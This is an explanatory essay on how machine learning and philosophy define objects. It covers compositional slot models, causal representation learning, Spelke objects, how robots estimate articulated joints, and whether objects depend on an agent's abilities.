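Brady and colleagues measure how far a generator is from being compositional by multiplying, for each pixel and each pair of slots, the strengths of the pixel's dependence on the two slots, then adding up the products. The total is zero for the true description of the lamps and 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5 for the scrambled one. They prove in a second theorem that an autoencoder has found the true slots if it brings both this total and its reconstruction error to zero.

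They tested this with 180 models trained on artificial data with two, three or five slots. A small network turned each slot's three numbers into 20 observed values, so the data were compositional by construction. All models that reduced both quantities far enough recovered the slots well, and those in which the first quantity stayed high did worse. The pattern was similar when the slots were correlated, as the cup and table are.

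They also examined three existing designs, including the widely used Slot Attention, on pictures of two to four simple shapes. Recovery tended to improve as the two quantities fell, even though the models had not been trained to be compositional. The models' slots had more room than the theorem allows and also picked up some information about other objects. The experiments therefore support the theorem where its assumptions hold, and suggest that it is still a useful guide when they are slightly violated.

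One assumption is that every combination of slot values is possible, even if the slots are correlated. Solid objects violate this assumption. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, notes that each domino on a table can be in any position, but no two can be in the same position at once. He concludes that a good description of a scene will often include combinations that never happen.

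### Occlusion, reflections and interaction asymmetry

Compositionality also fails wherever two objects affect the same pixel. Suppose the first lamp slides partly in front of the second, and its edge falls inside pixel 3. That pixel now changes if the front lamp moves or the rear lamp brightens, so its row has non-zero entries under both slots. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that, because of these border pixels, their theory does not yet fully cover occlusion. Reflections and translucent objects violate compositionality over larger areas.

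*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) relaxes the condition by allowing different objects to interact, as long as parts of the same object interact in a more complex way. In the paper's example, a car can change position without altering the structure of the street or the buildings. Moving only the front half of the car, however, would leave something that is no longer a car.

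Brady and colleagues define the complexity of an interaction by derivatives. If two numbers never affect the same pixel, they have no interaction. If a pixel equals a + b, both numbers affect it, but raising a by one unit adds the same amount whatever b is, so the second derivative with respect to a and b is zero and the interaction is of first order. If the pixel equals ab, the effect of a depends on b, the second derivative is 1, and the interaction is of second order. The new assumption is that, for some number n, different slots have interactions of at most order n, while the two parts of a slot, however it is divided, have an interaction of order n + 1. With n = 0, this reduces to the 2023 account. With n = 1, it covers an earlier result by Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues, in which the slots' contributions to a picture add up. Brady and colleagues prove their theorems for n up to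 2 and conjecture that they hold for larger n.

When the relaxed definition allows higher-order interactions between objects, it also requires higher-order interactions within each object, which can exclude something as ordinary as a tinted window. Let the window have opacity o and colour c, with brightness b behind it, so that a pixel equals oc + (1 − o)b. Opacity changes how strongly the background shows through, which is a second-order interaction between two objects, so n must be 2. The parts of the window's description must then have third-order interactions. But opacity and colour only multiply in this formula, which is second order, so the window fails the test.

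The 2024 paper also proves that, under further conditions, what a model learns carries over to combinations it has never seen, such as a chair on a beach. In the experiments, a model separated simple shapes more reliably with a penalty on interactions between slots than without one. Preliminary evidence suggested that the model with the penalty did about as well as designs like Slot Attention, which build in stronger assumptions about objects.

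### Combining slots with interventions

These theorems separate objects using still pictures, whereas the methods for controllable factors separate properties using changes. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches.

They start from a difficulty with identical objects. If a picture shows four blue balls, swapping two of them changes no pixel, so several lists of positions produce the same picture and no program can determine which is the true one. An earlier method by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues learned from pairs of pictures in which one property had shifted. Its score for correlation with the true properties was almost 1 when each ball had its own colour, but could not exceed 1/k for k balls, or 0.25 for four, when the colours were random.

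Mansouri and colleagues first use a variant of Slot Attention to divide the picture into objects, then apply the same encoder to every object. A matching step pairs each slot after the change with its counterpart before it. Sharing the encoder also reduces how many kinds of change the program needs in its training data. The earlier method needs one for each number in the scene, so four balls with two coordinates each require eight. With a shared encoder, two are enough, because what the program learns from shifting one ball sideways applies to all of them. They prove that this reduces the number required by a factor of k, the number of objects, and report good results on simple two- and three-dimensional images.

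The proof assumes that each object occupies its own pixels, which Mansouri and colleagues call a pragmatic approximation. They add in a footnote that what people interpret as an object often depends on a task or a choice of hierarchy. Their method finds the objects' properties efficiently once something else has determined what the objects are.

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such ideas work in more realistic scenes. The benchmark has 100,000 pairs of pictures from simulated homes, showing seven types of action on 24 types of object, and 2,632 pairs from videos of real kitchens. A program sees the scene before and after an action, such as opening or breaking something, and must name the action. The table gives the share of correct answers in simulated rooms with many objects.

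| Method | Familiar types of object | New types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no division into objects | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Network given the changed object's true outline | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Learned slots, averaged together | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Learned slots, every pair compared | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Learned slots, matched before and after | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Knowing the true object helped, especially with new types of object. The learned slots did worse than no slots, and when averaged, they scored about as well on new objects as random guessing among seven actions would. Part of the gap may come from the training, since the researchers adjusted the ordinary network to the task but kept the slot encoder fixed. But the slots produced blurred pictures and poor outlines, so they had probably failed to find the objects. On the real kitchen pictures with new types of object, the best method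 matched regions between the two pictures and scored 0.27, while an ordinary network scored 0.17.

An easier test, with one object per picture, checked the principle of independent mechanisms more directly. The network scored 0.96 on combinations of action and object from its training and 0.36 on new combinations. A second program could identify the type of object from the network's description of the action 87 per cent of the time, so the network had apparently been using the object to infer the action. A penalty for including information about the object in that description raised the score on new combinations to 0.41, and a penalty for changing too much of the scene's description at once raised it to 0.47. These gains are uncertain because the standard deviations were between 0.13 and 0.18.

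Liu and colleagues also restrict their data to changes that an agent could make. An agent in a kitchen can open a cupboard while leaving nearly everything else alone, but it cannot change the shape of the room to see what would follow. They call the comparisons that an agent can produce "actionable counterfactuals". So although the definition was supposed to do without agents, in practice it depends on what an agent can do.

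### Which changes count

Brady and colleagues' definitions mention neither agents nor actions, but the choice of numbers the generator takes as input already determines which changes are possible. If the two Lego blocks can be in different places, each has its own position and gets its own slot. If they are permanently glued, they share one position, x, but have separate colours, c and d. Suppose two pixels of the top block depend on x and c, and two pixels of the bottom block depend on x and d. Each pair has rank 2, but all four pixels together have rank 3, because x counts only once. Since 3 is less than 2 + 2, the glued blocks count as one object.

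A person could also reason that the factory could have made the top block red without affecting the bottom one, so there are two mechanisms and therefore two objects. Both answers apply the principle of independent mechanisms, but the first is based on moving the finished blocks and the second on changing how they were made.

Schölkopf and colleagues recognise the gap, writing that the equations of a causal model are arguably incomplete until someone specifies the set of possible interventions. They add that which variables a learner can extract, and how finely it divides them, depends on the changes it observes.

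The gap is hard to close because the usual definitions are circular. An intervention on a variable is an action that changes that variable and affects others only through it. To check the word "only", one must already know what causes what. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, break the circle by starting from a set of elementary actions and defining causal structure in terms of them. X causes Y if every elementary action is of one of two kinds:

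1. It changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y.
2. It leaves X alone and changes the relation between X and Y.

In Janzing and Garrido Mejia's main example, an urn holds red and blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove red balls. Suppose there are five of each. A swap that gives six blue and four red preserves the relation that red equals ten minus blue. Adding a red ball leaves the number of blue balls unchanged but changes the relation to red equals eleven minus blue. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If the player may add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction reverses, although the urn and its contents are the same. They conclude that in such cases causal direction depends on the available actions as well as the system.

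The cup on the waiter's tray fits the same pattern. Moving the tray also moves the cup and keeps the distance between them the same, but the cup can be lifted without moving the tray, which changes the distance. The tray's position is therefore a cause of the cup's position, and each has its own mechanism. If moving the tray is the only elementary action, the distance never changes, and the definition gives no reason to distinguish the cup from the tray. An action could count as elementary even if this waiter can't perform it, but something has to determine which actions count.

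*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out that Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition can rule out the standard diagram in which a confounder affects both a treatment and its outcome. The diagram is not valid if no action changes the confounder or the way the outcome depends on the other two variables. A mechanism that no action on the list can alter is missing from the causal structure, much as the fixed door's position was missing from the agent's controllable factors.

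### Actions as transformations

Cohen's framework makes the dependence on actions explicit and defines when a description is accurate. He treats an action as a function that maps each possible state of the world to a new state. After the agent acts, a process runs by itself and produces an outcome. With dominoes, the actions include placing one, removing one and choosing which to push. The process consists of pushing the chosen domino and waiting.

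In this framework, a mechanism is a way of predicting one variable from others that stays correct after many further actions. In a row of dominoes, the first domino's fall predicts the third's only until somebody removes the second. The second domino's fall still predicts the third's after changes elsewhere in the row, so that prediction counts as a mechanism, although a barrier between the two would invalidate it. Cohen calls an intervention surgical if it invalidates exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one. If a standard structural causal model describes the system, interventions on different variables have the same result in either order, but a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. For example, it doesn't matter whether somebody paints a cup or a jug first, but a cup painted red and then blue ends up blue.

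For Cohen, strictly speaking, a change of mechanism happens in the agent's model, because the underlying system does not come already divided into variables. He compares variables to the coordinates physicists choose to describe a system. Some divisions are still better than others. A model is accurate if acting in the world and then describing the result gives the same answer as describing the world first and then applying the corresponding action in the model.

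A model that gives a stack of two loose Lego blocks a single position is accurate if the only action is to slide the stack gently. If the actions also include lifting the top block, the model fails, because one position cannot describe two separated blocks. Once the set of actions is fixed, whether a one-object description works is therefore a fact about the blocks and does not depend on any agent's preference.

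### Whether physics can supply the list

The definition would need no agent if physics determines which changes are possible, an option Cohen considers. People can ask what would happen to the tides without the moon, though nobody can remove it, and he says it is unclear which imaginary actions a model should admit. He suggests one might argue that only physically possible actions matter, and cites David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto's proposal that the essential content of physical laws is the distinction between possible and impossible transformations.

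Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest that physics may help determine which actions are elementary. In quantum computing, researchers treat an operation as elementary because a known physical interaction carries it out. For some devices, one can also open the case and trace the wires from each knob to the component it controls. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that this approach works for abstract variables such as a country's national product. A Lego block, however, has a definite location, and a push lands somewhere on its surface.

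This reply works against the idea that two blocks become one object when a robot is too weak to separate them, because it is physically possible to separate the blocks whatever the robot can do. But it is also physically possible to saw a block in half or grind it to powder. If every possible change counts, each block is as many objects as it has separable fragments. A useful count requires ranking the changes as well as listing them, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave the question of why some actions are more elementary than others outside their framework.

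Force would give one such ranking. Suppose two stacked blocks separate at 10 newtons and a single block breaks at 1,000. These are facts about the plastic, like its melting point. With a limit of 1 newton the stack is one object, with a limit of 100 it is two, and with a limit of 10,000 it is a collection of fragments. None of these counts depends on who is pushing, but physics gives no reason to prefer one limit over another, and people usually choose one according to what they want to do with the blocks.

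## Hard cases for the definitions: stacks, hinges, cloth and things too heavy to move

The tests of moving together, separate control and independent mechanisms agree about a loose cup on a table but disagree about harder cases. A fair comparison needs the same limit on the pushes throughout, because the count of Lego blocks changed with the force allowed. The limit here is what an adult can do with bare hands by lifting, holding and sliding things without breaking anything.

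*Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact wording for the test of moving together. Two pieces of stuff belong to the same Spelke object if and only if, whatever action sets one of them in sustained motion, the other moves very little relative to it compared with how far they move overall. If somebody slides a plate 50 centimetres and a potato on it slips by 1 centimetre, the relative motion is 1/50 of the total, so the plate and potato pass as one object on this push. But they are separate objects under the definition, because rolling the potato across the plate moves it a long way relative to the plate.

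The definition covers every possible push, but a robot may have made only one, so the table has one column for all possible pushes and another for a single push. The column for separate control gives the number of parts the adult can move or turn without moving the rest.

| Case | Moves together, one push | Moves together, every push | Separately controllable | Independent mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
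| Plate with a potato on it | 1, if the push is on the plate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three stacked books, pushed from below | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two blocks glued together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Computer mouse and cursor | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cabinet with a hinged door | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Person moving a hand | A hand or a person | Many | Many | 1 |
| Cloth | A patch near the push | Many | Many | 1 |
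| Boulder, built-in sink or distant planet | No verdict | Merges with everything else that stays put | 0 | 1 each |

Defining objects by what happens under one push tends to give too few objects, while defining them by what happens under every push tends to give too many. The definition in the last column comes closest to ordinary judgement, but partly because the person applying it chooses which changes to consider. Someone who already thinks of the boulder as one thing will imagine the whole boulder lying somewhere else, but not its left half alone.

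### Stacks, glue and cursors

When Venkatesh and colleagues applied a virtual poke to the object at the bottom of a stack, SpelkeNet's segment included everything that object supported. They interpret this as evidence that the network has learned something about support. But the segment wrongly combines several objects into one, and the best fix is to push in several places. Pushing the bottom book of three moves all three, pushing the middle one moves two, and pushing the top one moves only that book. The results show the number of books and their order.

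SpelkeNet's automatic search pokes many places, but it scores each pair of pixels with a dot product. That score is symmetric, so it does not show whether the plate carries the potato or the potato carries the plate. More pushes also do not help if the potato has dried onto the plate, or if the robot can reach the stack only from below.

Motion also doesn't justify grouping a plate with its food but not with a napkin resting on it, as Venkatesh and colleagues want to do. Pushing the plate moves both the food and the napkin, and a hand can move either one by itself. They seem to base the grouping on the chore they have in mind, clearing a table.

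No permitted push gives a count of two for the glued blocks, but Chen and colleagues' training method might. Like the robots that had seen their own hands empty, their program first learns to outline a robot's arm. It then sets aside the motion that the arm accounts for and treats what is left as a new object. A program that had learned to recognise single Lego blocks could similarly set aside one block of a glued pair, treat the rest as another object and report two. But it would be counting the blocks that went into the pair, regardless of whether they can still move separately.

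A nested description keeps both answers by treating the glued blocks as one unit with two parts. Philosophers who study parts and wholes usually allow this. Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, asks when several things compose a further thing, which he calls the Special Composition Question. The parts are still objects when they compose something, so a nut, a bolt and the two screwed together could be three objects.

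Van Inwagen rejects the answer that things compose something whenever they touch, because two people who shake hands do not bring a new object into existence. He also rejects the answer that things compose something when they are fastened together. Two touching things are fastened if at most a few of the possible forces on them, of any direction and strength, would separate them without breaking, permanently deforming or otherwise damaging either. A nut on a bolt qualifies because almost nothing except unscrewing will separate them. A University of Colorado handout gives counterexamples, including a tangle of coat hangers, gum stuck to a shoe, and a handshake with the fingers interlocked. All of these would also pass a test of moving together under most pushes.

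When a computer mouse moves 5 centimetres to the right, the cursor may move 20 centimetres the same way. Chen and colleagues' definition treats them as two things because the distance between them changes. SpelkeNet's score depends only on whether a point moves in the direction of the poke, so it would group them if the network had learned how a mouse controls a cursor. Lifting the mouse off the desk shows that they can move separately, because the mouse moves and the cursor stays still. A test based only on separate control would therefore count the cursor as an object in its own right, although it is just a pattern of lit pixels and nothing solid travels across the screen. Spelke's principle of contact excludes the cursor, as it excludes shadows.

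### How a robot works out a hinge

A cabinet door can move while the cabinet stays still, but it stays attached to the cabinet. To describe this, a robot has to estimate the joint between them, which can be a hinge (a revolute joint) or a slider (a prismatic joint). The lifted Lego block seemed to have a prismatic joint.

Points on a hinged part move differently from points on a sliding part. If a door turns by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, a point 20 centimetres from the hinge moves 1 centimetre and a point 60 centimetres from it moves 3 centimetres. On a drawer, every point moves the same distance in the same direction.

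A program can often guess the joint before anything moves. *Query-Conditioned Articulation Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes one that estimates the type of joint and its axis from a single picture and a point marked on the part. But some drawers and hinged doors look identical when closed, so no amount of training data can teach a program to tell them apart from a picture, as Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation*. Their system starts with guesses and revises them as the robot pulls.

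1. A generative model looks at the closed object and proposes 200 hypotheses about the part. Each says that it is hinged, sliding or fixed, and gives an axis if there is one.
2. The arm acts on the part, and the program measures how far points on it have moved.
3. For each hypothesis, the program finds the amount of turning or sliding that best fits the measurements and adds up the squared errors that remain, S. It multiplies the hypothesis's probability by exp(−S/2σ²), where σ is the typical measurement error, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.
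4. The program averages the motions that the hypotheses predict, weighted by their probabilities, and gives the result to the policy that steers the arm.

Liu and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for opening the part and a smaller one for reducing uncertainty about the joint.

Suppose the two points on the door have moved 1 and 3 centimetres, and σ is 0.5 centimetres. The correct hinge fits perfectly, so S is 0. The best-fitting slider moves both points 2 centimetres, which leaves an error of 1 centimetre at each, so S is 2 and the factor is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the hinge now has a probability of 0.98. If the door had moved only a tenth as far, S would be 0.02 and the probability of a hinge would be 0.51, so the robot would learn almost nothing from a slight nudge. If the door does not move at all, both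 hypotheses fit perfectly with zero motion, and their probabilities do not change.

The ArticuRiddle test set, built to test the system, has 100 simulated objects with misleading looks. Half have handles in altered positions or orientations, and the rest have altered joints but look unchanged. The system opened 61.7 per cent of them, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier method and 48.0 per cent for a version of the system that never revised its initial guesses. On ordinary drawers not used in training, the version without revision opened 88.3 per cent and the full system 95.4 per cent, so a drawer's looks are usually a good guide to how it opens. Doors were harder, and the full system opened only 51.3 per cent of the ordinary ones not used in training.

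In a small test with a real arm, the system made ten attempts at each of two doors and two drawers. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on the doors and 17 of 20 on the drawers, and six of the ten failures came from a loose grip on the handle. Something else must first mark out the moving part, such as the door, before the system can learn how it is attached. The system handles one joint at a time and does poorly when the robot cannot produce visible motion.

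A pull that moves nothing can still be informative if the robot measures force. In *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects*, Buchanan, Röfer and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on a cabinet whose four doors look the same when shut but open in different ways. When the robot pulled backwards on a sliding door, the door did not move. A sensor in the robot's wrist recorded the resisting force F, and the program inferred that the door can move only in a direction v at right angles to F (v · F = 0). That left sideways and up or down. Their previous system lacked this step and could not open the sliding door. The new one succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts across the cabinet's doors, with a person choosing where it should grasp.

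By the same reasoning, failed pulls in three directions at right angles to each other would rule out every direction. That would mean the door is fixed or locked, or the pulls were too weak. Buchanan and colleagues' program assumes that there are exactly two parts and one joint, so it is not designed to conclude that there is no door.

### Trees of linked parts

A flat list of objects fits a cabinet badly, as counting degrees of freedom shows. A loose rigid object has six, three for position and three for orientation. Two loose objects have twelve in total, but only six if they are glued together. A cabinet with one hinged door has seven, which is more than one rigid object has but far fewer than two have.

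A tree can hold this information. The cabinet's body is at the root, the door branches from it through a hinge, a drawer branches from it through a slider, and the handle is fixed to the door. Each branch records the type of joint, its axis and how far open it is. Moving a part also moves everything further along its branch, so pushing the body moves the door too, while pushing the door moves the handle but not the body. A robot can use the tree to describe the cabinet as one object or as a body, a door and a drawer.

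The rank test for independent mechanisms also treats a movable cabinet as one object. Suppose two numbers give its position on the floor and a third gives the angle of its door. The pixels of the body then have rank 2, those of the door have rank 3, and all of them together have rank 3, which is less than 2 + 3. As with the glued blocks, the way the cabinet was made suggests two mechanisms instead, and the tree does not determine which answer is right. A plain tree also cannot represent parts linked in a closed loop, as in many folding chairs.

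### Hands and cloth

A person is also a tree of linked parts, but those parts often move together. Under Chen and colleagues' strict definition, a hand that waves once counts as a separate object, and the same applies to every finger joint. Venkatesh and colleagues avoid this by grouping whatever consistently moves together across many plausible outcomes.

Suppose that when a hand moves, the forearm moves with it with probability 0.9, the torso with probability 0.4 and a nearby chair with probability 0.05. A cut-off of 0.95 picks out the hand alone, 0.5 adds the forearm, and 0.3 adds the torso but not the chair. A program could keep all three nested groups rather than choose one cut-off. This seems the best way to handle people and animals, but it still misplaces the boundary of a person. A shirt moves with the torso nearly every time, while a hand often moves when the torso doesn't, so the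 probabilities tie the shirt to the torso more closely than they tie the hand to it.

Cloth has no fixed joints for a tree to record. Bohg and colleagues note that the methods they survey for jointed objects assume rigid parts and a limited set of joints. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* lists deformable objects among the things that make it hard to segment by motion, since some parts may move less than others or not at all. SpelkeNet's predicted chance of motion was about even across the whole segment for a laptop or a cardboard box, but often concentrated near the poke for cloth and plastic covers. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using this pattern to tell what an object is made of.

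Cloth is hard to count because the segment depends on where the poke lands. If the motion of a cloth falls by a tenth with each centimetre from the poke, it is down to about a third after 10 centimetres. Keeping only the points that move at least half as much as the poked point then gives a patch less than 7 centimetres in radius. A better method is to link neighbouring points. Points 1 centimetre apart always move by nearly the same amount, so a chain of links runs from one edge of the cloth to the other, much like the connected path in Spelke's rule of cohesion. The chain may also continue past the edge, because a tablecloth drags along the plates that stand on it. The program needs further pushes, on the plates themselves, to cut those links.

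### Things that nobody can push

Under Chen and colleagues' definition, two pieces belong to the same object unless some action moves one and leaves the other behind. An adult cannot move a boulder, a built-in sink or a distant planet, so the definition would make all three parts of one object. Their training procedure avoids this mistake by skipping any pair of points when neither has moved, because that gives no evidence about whether they are connected.

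An obvious way to save the definition is to say that the boulder is an object because it would move as a whole if somebody pushed hard enough. Van Inwagen makes a similar allowance. He asks what one would have to do to make some things compose something, and tells the reader to imagine being omnipotent, since the things may be quarks or stars. An omnipotent pusher could roll the boulder away and leave the ground where it is, and could also move a planet as a whole.

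Counting an immovable boulder as one object because it would move as a unit under enough force creates problems. Enough force would also break the boulder into fragments, as it would a single Lego block. Van Inwagen's clause about damage would exclude such a blow, but calling the split "damage" already assumes that the boulder was one thing. The clause doesn't settle the case of the glued blocks either, because people can disagree about whether prising them apart damages one object or releases two. The conditional is also hard to test, because a robot that cannot move a boulder has to infer what would happen from smaller stones that did move. SpelkeNet relies on this kind of inference for everything, including things that can be moved.

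More force is not always enough to separate an object from its surroundings. A shove strong enough to shift a built-in sink may tear out the worktop with it, while a fitter who undoes the clips can lift the sink out whole. The conditional for the sink must therefore include the right tools, not just a harder push, and specify which agent's tools and pushes count.

An object could also be defined by the attraction that holds its parts together, without anyone having to push it. Calosi (2022), in *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question*, examines a proposal by McKenzie and Muller that things compose something when they are in a common bound state. Roughly, this means that they attract each other too strongly to fly apart, because their total energy is less than they would need to separate completely. The rule applies to atoms and planets as well as cups.

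Calosi argues that it includes too much and leaves out too much. The Earth's gravity binds everything on it, so the front half of a trout, the back half of a turkey and the Earth together would compose an object. A suit or a pack of cards would not be one, because its parts can be any distance apart. Ranking bonds by strength does not remove the first problem, because a cup would then count as more firmly joined to the Earth than to its own handle. Taking a 300-gram cup completely out of the Earth's gravity would require about 19 million joules, while a fall from a table, which releases about 2 joules, may snap off its handle.

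### Necessary, sufficient or good evidence

An object need not be something an agent can move separately, since nobody can move a planet. Replacing "can" with "could, given enough force and the right tools" would include planets, but the test would then rely on a prior idea of what counts as breaking a thing. Separate control is also not enough to make something an object. A user can move a cursor without moving anything else on the screen, and can dim a room without moving anything.

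Among solid things within reach, separate movement is good evidence that there are at least two parts. It does not show that the parts are two objects in every sense that matters, because a door moves separately from its cabinet and the cards in a pack move separately from each other. Failure to separate is weaker evidence that there is only one part. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* holds that nobody can pin down a general definition of "object", but recommends the Spelke object as a useful notion in practice.

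A robot should therefore store which pushes moved which parts, and how often, along with its list of objects. If someone then asks it to move the cabinet, it can work out whether the door will move with it.

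## Whether objects are relative to an agent's abilities

A record of which pushes moved which parts depends on who did the pushing. A weak robot and a strong one could each spend a day on the same cabinet and end up with different records. If objects are whatever such a record separates, the two robots have been dealing with different objects. This is the thought behind ability-relativity, and the argument for it has four steps:

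1. An object is whatever is independently manipulable.
2. What is independently manipulable depends on an agent's action repertoire.
3. Action repertoires differ.
4. So which objects there are differs from one agent to another.

### Manipulable by whom

Agents' repertoires clearly differ. Robot arms vary in strength and reach, and a person can do things with a screwdriver that they cannot do without one. An agent's repertoire also changes over time, as when an infant begins to handle toys it could previously only watch.

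The problem is that "manipulable" leaves open who does the manipulating. If it means manipulable by the agent in question, the argument is valid, and it is true almost by definition that what an agent can manipulate depends on its repertoire. But the opening premise then means that an object is whatever this agent can move separately. Few people would accept that unless they already accepted the conclusion, and it implies that no planet is an object for the people living on it.

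"Manipulable" could instead mean manipulable by some possible process, whether or not any agent controls it. That makes the premise about objects more plausible, and it is close to what Schölkopf and colleagues mean when they write that objects permit separate interventions in principle. But what some possible process could separate does not depend on which robot is present, so the premise about repertoires fails. The argument seems convincing only if the reader takes "manipulable" broadly in the premise about objects and narrowly in the premise about repertoires.

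The conclusion that objects are relative to an agent's abilities is also ambiguous. It could mean that agents who look for objects by moving things will find different ones if they can move different things, or that which objects exist depends on what the agent can move. The argument about manipulation supports the first claim. The second needs further argument, as an example from astronomy shows. Mizar, the middle star in the handle of the Plough, looks like a single point of light to the naked eye and like two stars through a small telescope, but nobody concludes that the number of stars depends on the instrument. Anyone who defends the second claim has to explain why objects differ from stars in this respect.

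### Four parts in a row

In an invented example, four rigid parts, a, b, c and d, are joined in a row. A straight pull separates a from b at 5 newtons, b from c at 20, and c from d at 80. (Lifting a 100-gram apple takes about 1 newton.) Two parts belong together for an agent if nothing the agent can do changes their arrangement. A unit for that agent is a part together with every other part that belongs with it.

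"Arrangement" here means the position and orientation of one part as measured from the other. If Tₓ is the position and orientation of part x, written as a rigid motion, the arrangement of x and y is Tₓ⁻¹T_y. An action that leaves both T_a⁻¹T_b and T_b⁻¹T_c unchanged also leaves their product, T_a⁻¹T_c, unchanged. So a and c belong together whenever each belongs with b, and units never overlap. Distance alone would not ensure this, because the tip of each arm of a folding ruler stays at the same distance from the hinge pin while the distance between the tips changes.

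A robot that can pull with 10 newtons can separate only a from the rest, so it finds {a} and {b, c, d}. A robot that can pull with 50 newtons finds {a}, {b} and {c, d}. The stronger robot splits one of the weaker robot's units, {b, c, d}, and joins none.

In general, giving an agent more actions can split its units but never merge them. Suppose agent A has every action that agent B has, and some more. If none of A's actions changes the arrangement of two parts, none of B's does either. Any two parts that belong together for A therefore belong together for B, so each of A's units lies inside one of B's. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent could refine its controllable factors by gaining more control.

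The result holds only if the agent keeps its old abilities. A robot that swaps a fine gripper for a strong but clumsy one may become able to separate some things but lose the ability to separate others. The agents being compared must also start from the same situation. Gluing b to c changes the bonds in the row, so the next robot starts from a different situation, although the ability to glue may seem to have merged two units.

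Differences in strength alone therefore never produce conflicting divisions. A stronger robot can pull apart whatever a weaker one can, so its division is either finer or the same. Differences in skill, however, can produce conflicts. Suppose c and d are joined by a screw thread that resists a straight pull of up to 80 newtons but turns easily, and a third robot can only unscrew d. This robot finds {a, b, c} and {d}. Neither its division nor the 10-newton robot's is finer, since each robot can separate two parts that the other cannot.

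| Agent | Bonds it can undo | Units it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls with 10 newtons | a–b | {a}, {b, c, d} |
| Pulls with 50 newtons | a–b, b–c | {a}, {b}, {c, d} |
| Pulls with 100 newtons | All three | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} |
| Only unscrews d | c–d | {a, b, c}, {d} |
| 10-newton robot and unscrewing robot together | a–b, c–d | {a}, {b, c}, {d} |

When the last two robots pool their abilities, two parts belong together only if neither robot can change their arrangement. If one robot steadies the row while the other pulls, they might produce a finer division than the one in the table, but the refinement result rules out a coarser one.

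The example cannot show that a, b, c and d are the true objects, because it assumes from the start that they are. If c were described as two halves that separate at 500 newtons, a robot that could pull with 600 newtons would find five units.

### Abilities as a limit on discovery

The simplest interpretation of the example is that abilities limit which objects an agent can discover. The bonds have the same strengths whichever robot pulls, so the robots face the same row but have different evidence about it. This interpretation explains how a robot can be mistaken. Suppose the 10-newton robot drops the row, and the jolt puts 30 newtons on each bond, so both a and b come off. The robot had taken {b, c, d} for one object, and it can now infer that it failed to detach b only because its motor was weak.

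Someone who thinks that an agent's abilities determine what counts as an object could reply that {b, c, d} was one object until the fall broke it, as a fall breaks a vase. The fall does not refute this, but it does show that the strength of the bond between b and c was a property of the row all along, because that strength and the size of the jolt explain what happened without reference to the robot's own strength. There is therefore a strong case that the robot discovers bonds. The case that it discovers objects is weaker, because it can discover the right number of objects only if there is a right number, and a list of breaking strengths does not determine one.

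### Symbols that come from skills

The claim that an agent's abilities determine what is an object is hard to believe if taken literally, because giving the 10-newton robot a bigger motor would then turn b into an object without anyone touching the row. The claim is more plausible as an account of which divisions an agent's model of the world should include, and the best case for this version comes from research on planning.

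*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) uses a robot's skills to determine which symbols the robot needs in order to plan. A skill consists of a set of states in which the robot can start it, a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when to stop. A symbol names a set of states. For instance, "the cupboard is open" names every state of the room that would pass some test for an open cupboard.

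In their introductory example, an agent has to fetch a key and open a lock. It might be a simple agent on a small grid, the same agent on a much larger grid, or a real robot with cameras and joints. If it has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four yes-or-no variables are enough for planning in all three cases. They record whether the agent is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open.

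The general result concerns plans that the robot must be certain it can carry out. Suppose the robot is in some state in a set Z and intends to use one skill and then another. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which it can start the first and second skills, and let Z₁ be the set of states in which the first skill might leave it. The robot can be certain of carrying out the plan if and only if Z is a subset of I₁ and Z₁ is a subset of I₂. The same check works for a plan of any length. Representing where each skill can start and where it can lead is therefore sufficient for checking a plan, and Konidaris and colleagues show that it is also necessary.

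Low-level variables, such as individual coordinates, form one factor if any skill that changes one of them changes them all. This groups variables in much the same way as the four-part example groups parts. If a robot's only skill is to slide a tray, the positions of the cup and the jug on it form a single factor. Once the robot learns to lift the cup without moving the jug, the positions form two factors. The refinement result applies here too, because a new skill may separate variables that used to change together but cannot rejoin variables that an existing skill separates.

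Konidaris and colleagues tested the approach on Anathema Device, a two-armed mobile robot, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a light switch and a bottle. Its skills included driving between the cupboard and the cooler, opening and closing them, working the switch, and picking up and putting down the bottle. The robot used these skills 167 times to gather data, with each state of the room reduced to 30 numbers. It learned symbols from the data, including ones that a person would recognise as "the robot is at the cupboard" or "the cooler is open", and used them to plan.

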